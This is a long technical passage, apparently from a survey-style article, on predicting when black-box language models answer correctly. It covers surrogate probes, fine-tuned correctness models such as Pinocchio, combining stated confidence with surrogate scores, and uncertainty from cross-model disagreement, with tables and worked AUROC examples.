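The recipe varies little between studies. A clinic that wanted a score for drug questions would send the target several thousand questions with known answers, save the replies and mark each one right or wrong. It would then give the surrogate each question, usually followed by the target's reply, and train it to output a score C that is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The usual training loss for one answer is

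loss = −R log C − (1 − R) log(1 − C)

where R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Giving a wrong answer a score of 0.99 costs 4.6, while a score of 0.5 costs only 0.69. Suppose the surrogate can't tell a certain group of answers apart, and 80% of them are right. The average loss over that group is lowest when C is 0.8, so the training that teaches the surrogate to rank answers also pushes its scores toward calibrated probabilities. After training, the surrogate scores a new answer in a single pass, with no extra calls to the target.

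Methods differ in which part of the surrogate they train: a probe leaves the surrogate's weights alone, while fine-tuning changes them.

### Probes on the surrogate's hidden states

In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested probes on three small open models that they treated as closed. Because the models were actually open, they could compare a surrogate's hidden states with the target's own. Gemma-7B was the surrogate for the two Llama models, and LLaMA2-7B was the surrogate for Gemma-7B. The surrogate processed the question and the target's answer together. They fed its hidden states and token entropies into a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

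The table averages AUROCs over four tests (TriviaQA, CoQA, MMLU and machine translation). The "best token score" is the best of several untrained measures based on the target's own token probabilities, chosen separately for each test after the results were known.

| Target | Surrogate | Target's stated confidence | Target's best token score | Probe on the target's own states | Probe on the surrogate's states |
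|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Gemma-7B | 0.512 | 0.697 | 0.801 | 0.824 |
| Gemma-7B | LLaMA2-7B | 0.557 | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.811 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Gemma-7B | 0.524 | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.764 |

The surrogate's hidden states were nearly as useful as the target's own for predicting the target's mistakes. For LLaMA2-7B they were more useful on all four tests, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the surrogate, Gemma-7B, encodes more about whether Llama's answers are right. For the newer LLaMA3-8B, the surrogate did worse than the target's own states on every test and slightly worse than its best token score, which needs no training. Stated confidence was close to chance, as expected for models this small.

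A larger surrogate from the same family didn't help noticeably. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 was about as good as the 7-billion one at scoring Gemma's answers, and Gemma-7B was about as good as Gemma-2B at scoring Llama's.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to use hidden states instead of output probabilities. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so its hidden states may hold information about correctness that its output doesn't. In contrast, the output of an ideal classifier trained with the loss above would contain all the information about correctness available from its input, so its hidden states would add nothing.

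These probes were answer-aware, whereas *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a probe can predict from the question alone. It extends a workshop paper by the same group, *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which reported that smaller, weaker models could predict whether a frontier model would answer a factual question correctly. The 2026 study covers fifteen open surrogates, two stronger target models and six benchmarks. For each question, a lightweight probe takes the surrogate's embedding (a list of numbers derived from its hidden states) and predicts whether the target will answer correctly.

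With Llama3-8B as the surrogate, the AUROC was 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU. A likely reason for the gap is that a trivia question names its subject. In tests by Ashuach and colleagues, names and nouns alone preserved much of a probe's predictive power. An MMLU question may contain less information about whether a strong model will answer incorrectly. The probes were also weaker on SuperGPQA, which requires more reasoning.

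When the target could decline the questions with the lowest scores, its accuracy on the rest rose by up to 17.9%. The results held across different sampling settings, proportions of right answers and ways of combining the surrogate's hidden states into one embedding.

Zhu and colleagues found that the surrogate's size mattered less than what they call representational compatibility. A surrogate is compatible with a target if its embeddings align well with which questions the target gets right. This nearly restates what makes a probe work, so it doesn't identify a good surrogate in advance. The finding does suggest trying several open models on a few hundred graded answers rather than assuming the largest is best.

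### Training one correctness model on several targets

Fine-tuning can adapt the surrogate's whole computation to judging answers. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues published an early example for closed models, APRICOT, in 2024. As Hayes and colleagues describe it, APRICOT trains an auxiliary model to predict a language model's confidence from its inputs and outputs alone. Each auxiliary model serves one target, so a clinic that used three closed models would have to train three auxiliary models.

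Xiao and colleagues tested whether one correctness model could replace eight. They collected answers to MMLU questions from eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and graded them as in their self-prediction experiments. The answers averaged 198 tokens. The surrogate, Qwen3-8B, received the target's name, the question, the answer and an instruction to reply "yes" if the answer was correct and "no" otherwise. They used the surrogate's probability of "yes" as the score.

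A separate surrogate was trained on each target's graded answers, about 10,000 per target, and another was trained on all eight sets combined. Each was trained for one pass through its data and tested on new questions. The table compares their AUROCs.

| Target | Surrogate trained on this target | Surrogate trained on all eight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.848 | 0.878 | 0.030 |
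| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.031 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.038 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.803 | 0.849 | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.776 | 0.840 | 0.064 |
| Average | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.041 |

Joint training helped for every target. It also raised the average AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.869 to 0.901 and improved results for both targets reported on Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries. Training on MMLU and TriviaQA together added about another 0.01.

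Part of the gain comes from more training, since the joint surrogate learned from eight times as many graded answers. When Xiao and colleagues trained both surrogates until they stopped improving, the AUROCs for Llama3.1-8B rose to 0.894 with single-target training and 0.912 with joint training, and the gap shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. A user who can grade only one target's answers therefore loses less than one would expect from the table.

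The surrogate did worse on the stronger targets. Its AUROC was between 0.867 and 0.894 for the four targets with up to 8 billion parameters and between 0.840 and 0.865 for the larger ones. All eight targets were open models, and none was as capable as today's leading closed models, so the AUROC could be even lower for those.

The benefit of training depends on what the surrogate could already do. Without training, Qwen3-8B ranked Llama3.1-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.819. Training on that target's graded answers added about 0.04, and joint training added about 0.07. Xiao and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen3-32B without training. It stated its confidence in the target's answer after seeing the target's graded answers to five similar questions. This method reached an AUROC of 0.862 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.796 for Gemma3-27B, but it was about 20 times slower, at 2.6 seconds per answer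 against 0.125.

Calibration improved much more than ranking did. Both trained surrogates had an average ECE of about 0.025 on MMLU. This low error depended on the batch size, which is the number of examples the surrogate processes before each update of its weights. When the batch size was reduced from 16 to 1, a surrogate trained on Qwen2.5-7B's answers became slightly better at classifying answers as right or wrong but more overconfident, and its ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.146.

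### What the surrogate gains from the answer

Xiao and colleagues also trained surrogates with parts of the input missing. The next table gives the AUROCs for Llama3.1-8B's answers to MMLU questions.

| Input | Surrogate trained on this target | Surrogate trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

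The answer letter added 0.07 to 0.08. A single letter has no style or hedges, so nearly all of this gain must come from the surrogate's own knowledge of which option is right. The full response added another 0.04 to 0.05. Xiao and colleagues attribute this second gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But the full responses also contain explanations and calculations in which a surrogate may detect mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of phrasing.

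The second gain may be harder to get from current closed models. Some return only a short answer without their reasoning, so the surrogate gets little more than the equivalent of the letter.

The target's name mattered less to the joint surrogate's predictions than the target's answer did. When the input included the answer letter, removing the name lowered the surrogate's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Xiao and colleagues used answer letters in this test because longer answers might reveal which model wrote them.

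### Pinocchio

Hayes and colleagues applied the recipe to closed models, including some of the strongest available in 2026. Pinocchio's main version is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images as well as text. Its input lists the name of the benchmark, the name of the target, the question and the answer. It then asks whether the answer is correct, offering "(i)" for no and "(ii)" for yes. The score uses only the logits z of these two options:

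C = e^(z_ii) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_ii))

If the logit for "yes" is 2 and the logit for "no" is 1, the score is 0.73.

The training data consist of 32,419 graded responses from seven models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Kimi 3 and Qwen3.5-397B. The main difficulty was finding enough wrong answers, because strong models make few errors on popular tests such as MMLU. Hayes and colleagues therefore looked for benchmarks on which strong models score between about 20% and 80%, and chose nine with text only and eleven that combine text with images. Adding the image questions also improved results on text when graded text answers were scarce. With 1,000 text examples, AUROC rose from 0.730 to 0.789.

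Automatic matching graded the answers on 15 benchmarks, and GPT-5-mini graded those on the other five. Refusals and empty replies counted as wrong. All answers to each question went into the same set, either training or test, so Pinocchio could not have learned the test questions.

The next table shows the main comparison, on 1,953 test responses.

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 |
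| Target's stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 |
| Target's stated confidence, recalibrated with Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence combined with response length | 0.649 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5-mini as an untrained judge | 0.532 | 0.110 |

Pinocchio ranked the answers far better than the alternatives did. It was better calibrated than raw stated confidence but worse calibrated than recalibrated stated confidence, so a clinic should check the scores on its own graded answers before treating 0.9 as a 90% probability.

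Hayes and colleagues appear to compare Pinocchio with stated confidence on only the three less capable targets. Their breakdown by target lists AUROCs for only GPT-5-mini (0.886 for Pinocchio against 0.645 for stated confidence), GPT-5.2 (0.858 against 0.637) and Qwen3.5 (0.835 against 0.569). A separate table gives Pinocchio AUROCs of 0.852 to 0.862 for GPT-5.6, the two Claude models and Kimi 3, but no figures for their stated confidence. The results therefore show that a trained surrogate can rank the answers of newer closed models about as well as those of the less capable targets, but not how much better it does than the newer models' stated confidence.

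The surrogate's size made almost no difference. Averaged over the four newer targets, the AUROC was 0.857 for a 2-billion-parameter version, 0.863 for 4 billion and 0.859 for 8 billion. A text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters reached 0.861 on text answers. The amount of training data mattered more, although 5,000 graded responses were enough to reach 96% of the full performance.

An AUROC of 0.863 still leaves many answers for people to check. A user who accepted the highest-scoring answers until accuracy fell to 90% would accept 29% of them for GPT-5-mini, 35% for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Qwen3.5. Hayes and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who starts with the lowest scores has to check 79% of the answers to raise overall accuracy to 95%. They give 100% for a reviewer who checks in random order, but that seems too high. About 53% of the answers were right to begin with, so a reviewer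 who corrected every error they found would reach 95% after checking about 89% of the answers at random, which makes the saving about 10 points instead of 21.

### How much of the result comes from the choice of benchmarks?

Pinocchio's 0.863 is a pooled AUROC, calculated over answers from all 20 benchmarks. Some are much harder than others. The targets answered 88% of questions correctly on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A score can therefore get a high pooled AUROC just by being higher for easy benchmarks than for hard ones.

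Consider a score that ignores the question and the answer and gives every response the average accuracy of its benchmark, such as 0.88 for MMMU and 0.17 for Humanity's Last Exam. Based on the published accuracies and sample sizes, its pooled AUROC would be about 0.75. This is because only about 4% of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer come from the same benchmark. In the other 96%, knowing the benchmarks is often enough to rank the right answer above the wrong one.

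This crude score would have beaten every alternative in the comparison, including the targets' stated confidence. Pinocchio's 0.863 should therefore be compared with 0.75 rather than 0.5. Pooling the benchmarks also lowers the score for stated confidence if a model states similar confidence on easy and hard benchmarks, even if its confidence ranks the answers within each benchmark fairly well.

Within a single benchmark, the benchmark's name can't help. Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.793 over the 20 benchmarks, so it does more than recognize hard benchmarks. But the results varied widely:

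| Benchmark | Type of question | Targets' accuracy | Pinocchio's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Regularly updated mathematics, coding and reasoning | 64% | 0.958 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with diagrams | 40% | 0.944 |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | 28% | 0.871 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 21% | 0.773 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text) | Expert-level questions from many fields | 17% | 0.766 |
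| ChemBench | Chemistry | 73% | 0.671 |
| GPQA | PhD-level science, multiple choice | 71% | 0.653 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (images) | Expert-level questions with images | 19% | 0.557 |

Each figure is based on roughly 60 to 120 responses, so some of the spread is noise. The AUROC for GPQA has a sampling error of about 0.06. Even so, the low results for GPQA and ChemBench matter to the physician, whose questions are more like specialized science than mathematics puzzles. On these two benchmarks and PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions, Pinocchio gave 17% to 22% of the wrong answers a score above 0.8.

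Hayes and colleagues don't report the AUROC of stated confidence for each benchmark, so Pinocchio's advantage within a benchmark could be much smaller than the pooled gap of 0.25 or just as large.

A related analysis of five benchmarks, chosen to stand in for a telehealth service, looks more encouraging. With a threshold of 0.9, Pinocchio passed 27% of the answers, and 4.1% of those were wrong. But Pinocchio's AUROC of 0.898 was again pooled over benchmarks of very different difficulty, including Humanity's Last Exam. The analysis also used 1,006 responses, about twice as many as these benchmarks contribute to the main test set. Hayes and colleagues don't say whether all 1,006 were held out of training.

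Users' own questions don't come with a benchmark name. When Hayes and colleagues removed the names of both the benchmark and the target, the pooled AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the target's name lowered it to 0.850, so most of the drop came from removing the benchmark's name. On a similar mix of questions, a user should expect an AUROC closer to 0.813. Even that score partly reflects recognizing the benchmark, because a question's wording can reveal what kind of test it comes from.

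### Does Pinocchio use the content of the answer?

Hayes and colleagues tested this on 397 questions that at least one target got right and at least one got wrong, with 2,389 answers in total. Within each question, Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.726, compared with 0.5 for any score that ignores the answer. This means that, given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, Pinocchio would rank the right one higher roughly three-quarters of the time.

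This is the cleanest evidence that Pinocchio distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because neither the benchmark nor the difficulty of the question can contribute to the result. The researchers also ran a permutation test, in which they shuffled the "right" and "wrong" labels among the answers to each question. This preserves the question's difficulty but breaks any link between an answer and its grade. Pinocchio's pooled AUROC on these questions was 0.742 with the real labels, higher than with any of the shuffled ones.

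Another possible shortcut is the target's name. If Claude Opus 5 is right more often than GPT-5-mini, Pinocchio could do better than chance by favoring answers labeled as coming from Claude. The researchers therefore kept the label fixed and swapped in the other models' answers to the same question. The AUROC was still 0.705. This rules out the label as the main explanation, but a surrogate could also pass this test by recognizing the stronger models' writing style in the answers.

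Further tests changed one part of the input at a time:

| Change to the input | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.863 |
| Question left blank | 0.805 |
| Response cut to 200 characters instead of 800 | 0.790 |
| Response extended to 3,000 characters | 0.869 |
| Hedges such as "maybe" removed | 0.864 |
| Hedges added | 0.857 |

Hayes and colleagues conclude that Pinocchio uses both the question and the answer, because blanking the question lowered the AUROC but left most of the signal intact. But the names of the benchmark and the target were still available, and the benchmark's accuracy alone is enough for an AUROC of about 0.75. Answers also often repeat much of the question. The drop from 0.863 to 0.790 when the response is shorter is better evidence that the text of the answer matters.

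Adding hedges lowered the average score by 0.056 but had little effect on the ranking. Length also explains little, with an AUROC of 0.570 when used alone. Pinocchio must therefore use other features of the answer, which these tests don't identify. Many of the correct answers it scored below 0.1 were terse or had an unusual format, which suggests that the score depends on an answer's form as well as its content.

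### The target's uncertainty or a second opinion?

A trained surrogate could predict errors in two ways. It could learn how reliable the target is on different kinds of questions, or it could check the answer itself, as a second grader would. Bayes' rule shows how the two fit together:

odds that the answer is right = odds before checking × (probability of the check's result if the answer is right / probability of that result if it is wrong)

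Suppose the target is right on 90% of drug-interaction questions, so the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1 before the surrogate checks it. The surrogate then flags the answer, for example because it contradicts something the surrogate learned in training. If the surrogate flags wrong answers three times as often as right ones, the odds fall to 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. If the target were right on only 60% of the questions, the same flag would lower the probability to 0.33.

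Only the first factor describes the target's uncertainty. The second depends on the answer and on the surrogate's knowledge. If the target gave opposite answers to the physician's question on two runs, the second grader, if good, would score one high and the other low, even though the target was equally uncertain both times. Liu and colleagues accept this, and define the quantity they want to estimate as a property of the question and the answer, regardless of which model wrote the answer.

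Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that both factors matter. A surrogate that received only the question and the target's name reached an AUROC of 0.781, and adding the answer letter raised it to 0.852. Removing the target's name lowered the AUROC by only 0.005 in that study and 0.013 for Pinocchio, so most of what these surrogates learned about reliability seems to be which questions are hard for language models in general.

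Xiao and colleagues use the first factor to distinguish correctness models from reward models, which score answers to train other models. A reward model should ignore which model wrote an answer, because it would otherwise reward weak answers from models with a good record. On problems far beyond its own knowledge, a reward model can only guess, but a correctness model can still give a useful score because it has learned how often models fail on such problems.

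Pinocchio may predict mistakes by detecting features that wrong answers tend to share, rather than by solving the problem itself and comparing its solution with the target's. If it compared solutions, a larger surrogate should do better because it can solve more problems, but the version with 0.8 billion parameters did as well as the one with 8 billion. Pinocchio also doesn't seem to find the point where an argument goes wrong, since its AUROC was only 0.53 when Hayes and colleagues used it to judge individual steps in a chain of reasoning. Features shared by wrong answers are useful as long as new answers resemble the ones in training.

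Grading may also require less ability than answering. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains classifiers on the hidden states of small models to reproduce large judge models' scores for solutions to mathematics and science problems. With models of around 1.7 billion parameters, the classifiers often came close to the large judges and did much better than prompting the small models for a score. This would explain how a small surrogate can contain useful information about answers it could not have produced, even though GPT-5-mini, prompted for a verdict without training, barely beat chance in the comparison by Hayes and colleagues.

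A correctness predictor can also work without a surrogate, which can keep it closer to the target's own uncertainty. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) ask the target follow-up questions after it answers, then train a linear model on the probabilities of its responses to predict whether the answer was correct. This model sometimes predicted better than linear models trained on the target's internals. Training still requires graded answers, and scoring each new answer requires more calls to the target. With a text-only API, the user would also have to estimate the response probabilities from repeated samples.

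## How should surrogate signals be mixed with signals from the target?

The target's stated confidence can reflect facts that only the target has stored, and a surrogate's score can reveal doubtful questions on which the target sounds sure. A user who has both numbers doesn't have to choose between them. Shrivastava and colleagues combined them in a weighted average:

C_mix = (1 − α) × C_target + α × C_surrogate

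With α = 0 only the stated confidence counts, and with α = 1 only the surrogate's score does. When α is tiny, the surrogate only breaks ties between answers with the same stated confidence. With α = 0.001, for example, it can shift a score by at most 0.001, which is enough to order two answers both stated at 0.9 but too little to reverse the order of one stated at 0.9 and one stated at 0.8.

### What mixing added for GPT-4

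The table gives averages over the 12 multiple-choice sets of the 2023 study, with Llama 2 as the surrogate.

| Score for GPT-4's answers | Selective AUC | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 | 0.164 |
| Llama 2's confidence | 82.1% | 0.657 | 0.242 |
| Stated confidence, ties broken by Llama 2 | 83.0% | 0.692 | 0.173 |
| Mixture, α = 0.4 | 83.4% | 0.699 | 0.123 |
| Stated confidence with self-consistency | 82.8% | 0.719 | 0.187 |
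| Mixture with self-consistency | 84.6% | 0.741 | 0.164 |

Neither signal alone had an AUROC much above 0.65, but using one to break ties in the other raised it to 0.692. That gain of 0.042 is about three times the rough noise estimate of 0.014 for an average over these sets, so the results support using a surrogate alongside GPT-4's stated confidence much more strongly than using it as a replacement.

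Shrivastava and colleagues seem to have chosen the weight of 0.4 on the evaluation questions. They tried values of α from 0 to 1 and report the one with the best average over the tasks (0.4 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for Claude-v1.3), and they describe no separate questions for tuning. Choosing the weight this way slightly overstates the mixture's benefit. But tie-breaking needs no tuning, and it improved selective AUC by 2.5 points, compared with 2.9 for the mixture.

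For the 84.6% in the last row, the researchers replaced GPT-4's single stated confidence with one from a method by Xiong and colleagues, which samples GPT-4 five times and combines the results. That method reached 82.8% without a surrogate, so Llama 2 added only 1.8 points of selective AUC and 0.022 of AUROC. Sampling GPT-4 five times also gave a better AUROC than mixing Llama 2 with GPT-4's single stated confidence (0.719 against 0.699), though a slightly lower selective AUC.

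The best weight differed between subjects. On conceptual physics, where Llama 2's confidence was much better than GPT-4's, the mixture had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.589 for tie-breaking. On MedQA, where Llama 2's confidence was the weaker signal, tie-breaking had an AUROC of 0.750 and the mixture 0.731. On TruthfulQA, where Llama 2's confidence was close to useless for GPT-4's answers, the mixture had a lower AUROC than stated confidence alone.

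Tie-breaking has the opposite weakness, because the stated confidence decides every pair that isn't tied. Shrivastava and colleagues also applied it to Llama 2's own answers, using Llama 2's token probabilities to break ties in its stated confidence. The AUROC was 0.699, against 0.738 for the token probabilities alone. Giving the stated confidence priority lowered the AUROC because Llama 2's stated confidence was barely better than chance.

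Mixing also improved GPT-4's calibration on average, because GPT-4's stated confidence tended to be too high and Llama 2's too low, and the two errors partly canceled, largely by chance. On OpenbookQA, where GPT-4's stated confidence was already well calibrated, the mixture raised the ECE from 0.038 to 0.159. Recalibrating the mixed score on graded answers is safer than relying on the errors to cancel.

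With a weaker surrogate, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the mixture still kept 66% of the gain in selective AUC. Another closed model can also serve as the surrogate. Mixing in Claude-v1.3's stated confidence raised GPT-4's selective AUC by 2.1 points.

### A worked example

Suppose a target answers eight questions and gets four right. It states a confidence of 0.9 for five answers and 0.7 for the other three.

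| Answer | Grade | Stated confidence | Surrogate's score | Mixture, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.860 |
| B | right | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.820 |
| C | right | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.732 |
| D | wrong | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.740 |
| E | wrong | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.640 |
| F | right | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.660 |
| G | wrong | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.720 |
| H | wrong | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| AUROC | | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |

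There are 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Stated confidence orders six of them correctly, reverses two and ties on eight. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (6 + 4)/16 = 0.625. The surrogate's score orders 12 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. Breaking the eight ties with the surrogate's score orders six of them correctly, which brings the total for stated confidence to 12 out of 16, also 0.75.

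The mixture gets 13 pairs right. Compared with tie-breaking, it corrects the order of E and F. F is right but has a stated confidence 0.2 lower than E's, while its surrogate score is 0.35 higher. The surrogate's preference outweighs the stated confidence when

gap in surrogate's scores > ((1 − α)/α) × gap in stated confidence

At α = 0.4, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so a gap of 0.35 is enough to put F above E. The surrogate also gives the wrong answer G a score 0.27 higher than the right answer C. That gap is too small to outweigh the difference in stated confidence, so C stays above G.

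The gain is sensitive to the choice of α. At α = 0.5 the required gap falls to 0.2, G moves above C, and the AUROC drops back to 0.75. The AUROC is 0.8125 only when α is between about 0.36 and 0.43 or between 0.67 and 0.80. A weight chosen on a few dozen graded answers could easily depend on one or two pairs like these.

Mixing can also rank answers worse than stated confidence alone does. Suppose the surrogate makes the same mistake as the target on question E and scores the wrong answer 0.95 instead of 0.25. That answer then ranks above every right answer, and both tie-breaking and the mixture have an AUROC of 0.5625, below the 0.625 for stated confidence alone.

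Tie-breaking therefore helps when the surrogate orders more than half of the tied pairs correctly. A larger α helps further only if most of the additional pairs it reverses were in the wrong order. Even with a high-AUROC surrogate, both can fail to help if the pairs it orders correctly are mainly those that stated confidence already orders correctly.

The choice of α also depends on the scales of the two scores. If a target's stated confidence always lies between 0.9 and 1 while the surrogate's score runs from 0.25 to 1, the surrogate's score will mostly determine how answers are ranked, even at α = 0.4. A user with a few hundred graded answers can avoid this by fitting a logistic regression that learns a weight for each score, then checking the result on other graded answers.

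If a newer target's stated confidence takes more distinct values, a surrogate signal has fewer ties to break. Averaging the stated confidence over several samples has the same effect. Combining signals is still useful. In Wang and Zhang's 2026 evaluation, hybrid methods that combined several signals from the target itself performed well under most conditions, though no method was best in all of them.

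### Comparing the target's answers with other models' answers

Repeated samples from the target can't expose a mistake that the target makes every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, address this by also sampling other models. Let s be the similarity in meaning between two answers, with 1 for the same meaning. They compute

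AU = 1 − average s between the target's own answers

TU = 1 − average s between the target's answers and the other models' answers

EU = TU − AU

AU stands for aleatoric uncertainty, EU for epistemic uncertainty and TU for total uncertainty. DisAAD also uses the first two names, but for unrelated quantities computed from logits.

Suppose all ten of the target's sampled answers to the physician are that the drugs don't interact, so AU is 0. If 80% of the other models' sampled answers are that the drugs do interact, and s is 0 for opposite answers, TU and EU are both 0.8. If the other models' answers all match the target's, all three quantities are 0.

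TU, which Hamidieh and colleagues present as the sum of AU and EU, measures only the disagreement between models, because AU cancels out of the sum. It is therefore a finer version of the agreement signal, averaged over several samples from each model. In their main experiments, the target is also one of the five models in the comparison set, so its own inconsistency still makes up about a fifth of TU.

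The choice of comparison models matters because TU uses their answers as a stand-in for the truth. Hamidieh and colleagues want models that cover a range of plausible answers, differ in more than random noise and are about equally reliable, so that each can count equally. They chose five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They used each in turn as the target. When they instead compared the target with copies of itself that had noise added to their weights, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

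To test whether disagreement catches repeated errors, they divided the answers into thirds by AU. In the most self-consistent third, wrong answers had higher EU than right ones. This difference was also clear in the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, where the target nearly always gave the same answer, but it faded as AU rose. Wrong answers probably had higher EU because there is usually one correct answer and many wrong ones. Models that answer correctly therefore agree, while a mistake that comes from one model's training is less likely to appear in another model's answers, though disagreement can't detect mistakes that all the models share.

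When each score used ten samples in total, TU had a higher average AUROC than AU on all ten tasks. TU averaged 0.733 compared with 0.582 for AU on HotpotQA, and 0.800 compared with 0.659 on CoQA, but only 0.557 compared with 0.533 on TruthfulQA. The individual figures are noisy because the researchers used just 100 questions per task. On CoQA, the models answered 93% to 97% of the questions correctly, so each AUROC is based on only three to seven wrong answers.

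On TriviaQA, taking one sample from each of the five models worked better than taking 20 samples from the target. AU, computed from the 20 target samples, had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on the target. TU, computed from the five samples, had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93, and it was at least 0.08 higher than AU's for every target.

The similarity measure can lose some of this signal. Hamidieh and colleagues mainly compared answers by their sentence embeddings, which may be similar for "the drugs interact" and "the drugs do not interact" because the two sentences share most of their words. When the researchers instead used a model that checks whether one answer implies the other, TU improved for all five targets on TriviaQA, for example from 0.815 to 0.885 for Mistral.

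### When disagreement misleads

TU lowered the AUROC in 8 of the 50 combinations of model and task, and Llama 3.1 was the target in five of them. On GSM8K, where Llama was the most accurate of the five models, TU lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. EU alone had an AUROC of 0.346 there, well below chance, so the other models disagreed with Llama more when it was right. Comparing a leading closed model with small open ones carries the same risk on hard questions.

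A stronger target doesn't always cause this problem. On TriviaQA, TU still beat AU when the target was Qwen2.5-32B and the comparison models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, although both scores tended to get worse as the target grew.

Tasks with many acceptable answers cause a different problem, since two good summaries of an article can differ in meaning. Across tasks, EU worked better where the models tended to succeed on the same questions (a correlation of 0.72). Where they succeeded on different questions, a right answer from one model often looked doubtful because the others gave wrong answers.

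Hamidieh and colleagues tested two closed models on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison answers may have come from open models or from the two closed models themselves, so these results are weak evidence for open surrogates in particular.

A model can be trained to learn how much weight to give agreement. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small text model, on graded answers from 12 open models. One version took a single target's answer as input, and another took the answers of all the models in a group and scored each answer. The group version beat earlier methods, but the best version overall used a single answer and focal loss, which concentrates training on the examples BERT gets most wrong.

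That ranking is based on wins across four measures, three of which improve with better calibration. Agreement looks more useful for ranking answers. With the standard loss, using the other models' answers as input raised selective AUC by 0.02 to 0.06 in seven of eight comparisons for Gemma2-27b and Llama3-70b.

A user can also save money by consulting a second model only on some questions. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) describes a method that measures the target's self-consistency, then queries a verifier model selectively. The method cuts computation by up to 28% while keeping 95% of the largest possible gain, but it needs graded answers to set its thresholds. Hamidieh and colleagues object that it skips the most self-consistent answers, where they found disagreement most informative. Both findings can be true, because a small average loss may fall mostly on confident errors, which a clinic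 that checks only doubtful answers would never review.

### Sampling the target and reading the samples with an open model

Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, take the samples from the target alone and use an open model, which they call a proxy, to process them. They designed the method for models that handle images, audio or video as well as text. The proxy reads the question with each of the k sampled answers and returns two things: an embedding, scaled to length 1, and the probability pᵢ that the proxy gives to the whole answer. The uncertainty score is

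V = U + w × Q

U = (1/2k) × log det(ΦΦᵀ + εI)

Q = (1/k) × Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The rows of Φ are the embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The determinant measures the squared volume that the embeddings span, so U is higher when the answers differ more in meaning. For two answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of c, the determinant is about 1 − c². Near-identical answers with c = 0.99 have a determinant of about 0.02 and a U of about −0.98, while quite different answers with c = 0.5 have a determinant of about 0.75 and a U of about −0.07. The weight w puts U and Q on a similar scale and can be set using only ungraded questions.

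If the target computed its own probabilities, the expected value of Q would be the chance that two of its random answers differ. With a proxy, it is the chance that a random answer from the target differs from a random answer from the proxy. This equals Hamidieh and colleagues' TU if s is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others. UMPIRE therefore also measures disagreement between models, but without generating any answers from the proxy. However, it counts two wordings of the same answer as different.

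Lau and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o with 3,000 questions about photographs from the VQAv2 benchmark. The AUROC was 0.890 with LLaVA-1.5-13B as the proxy, 0.893 with the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.839 with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Again, a larger proxy was no better, but changing the model family changed the AUROC by about 0.05.

A second experiment helps explain this difference. The target was LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose internals are open, so the researchers could compare each proxy with the target's own embeddings and probabilities.

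| Model that reads the samples | AUROC of U | AUROC of Q | AUROC of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.859 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.861 | 0.836 | 0.863 |
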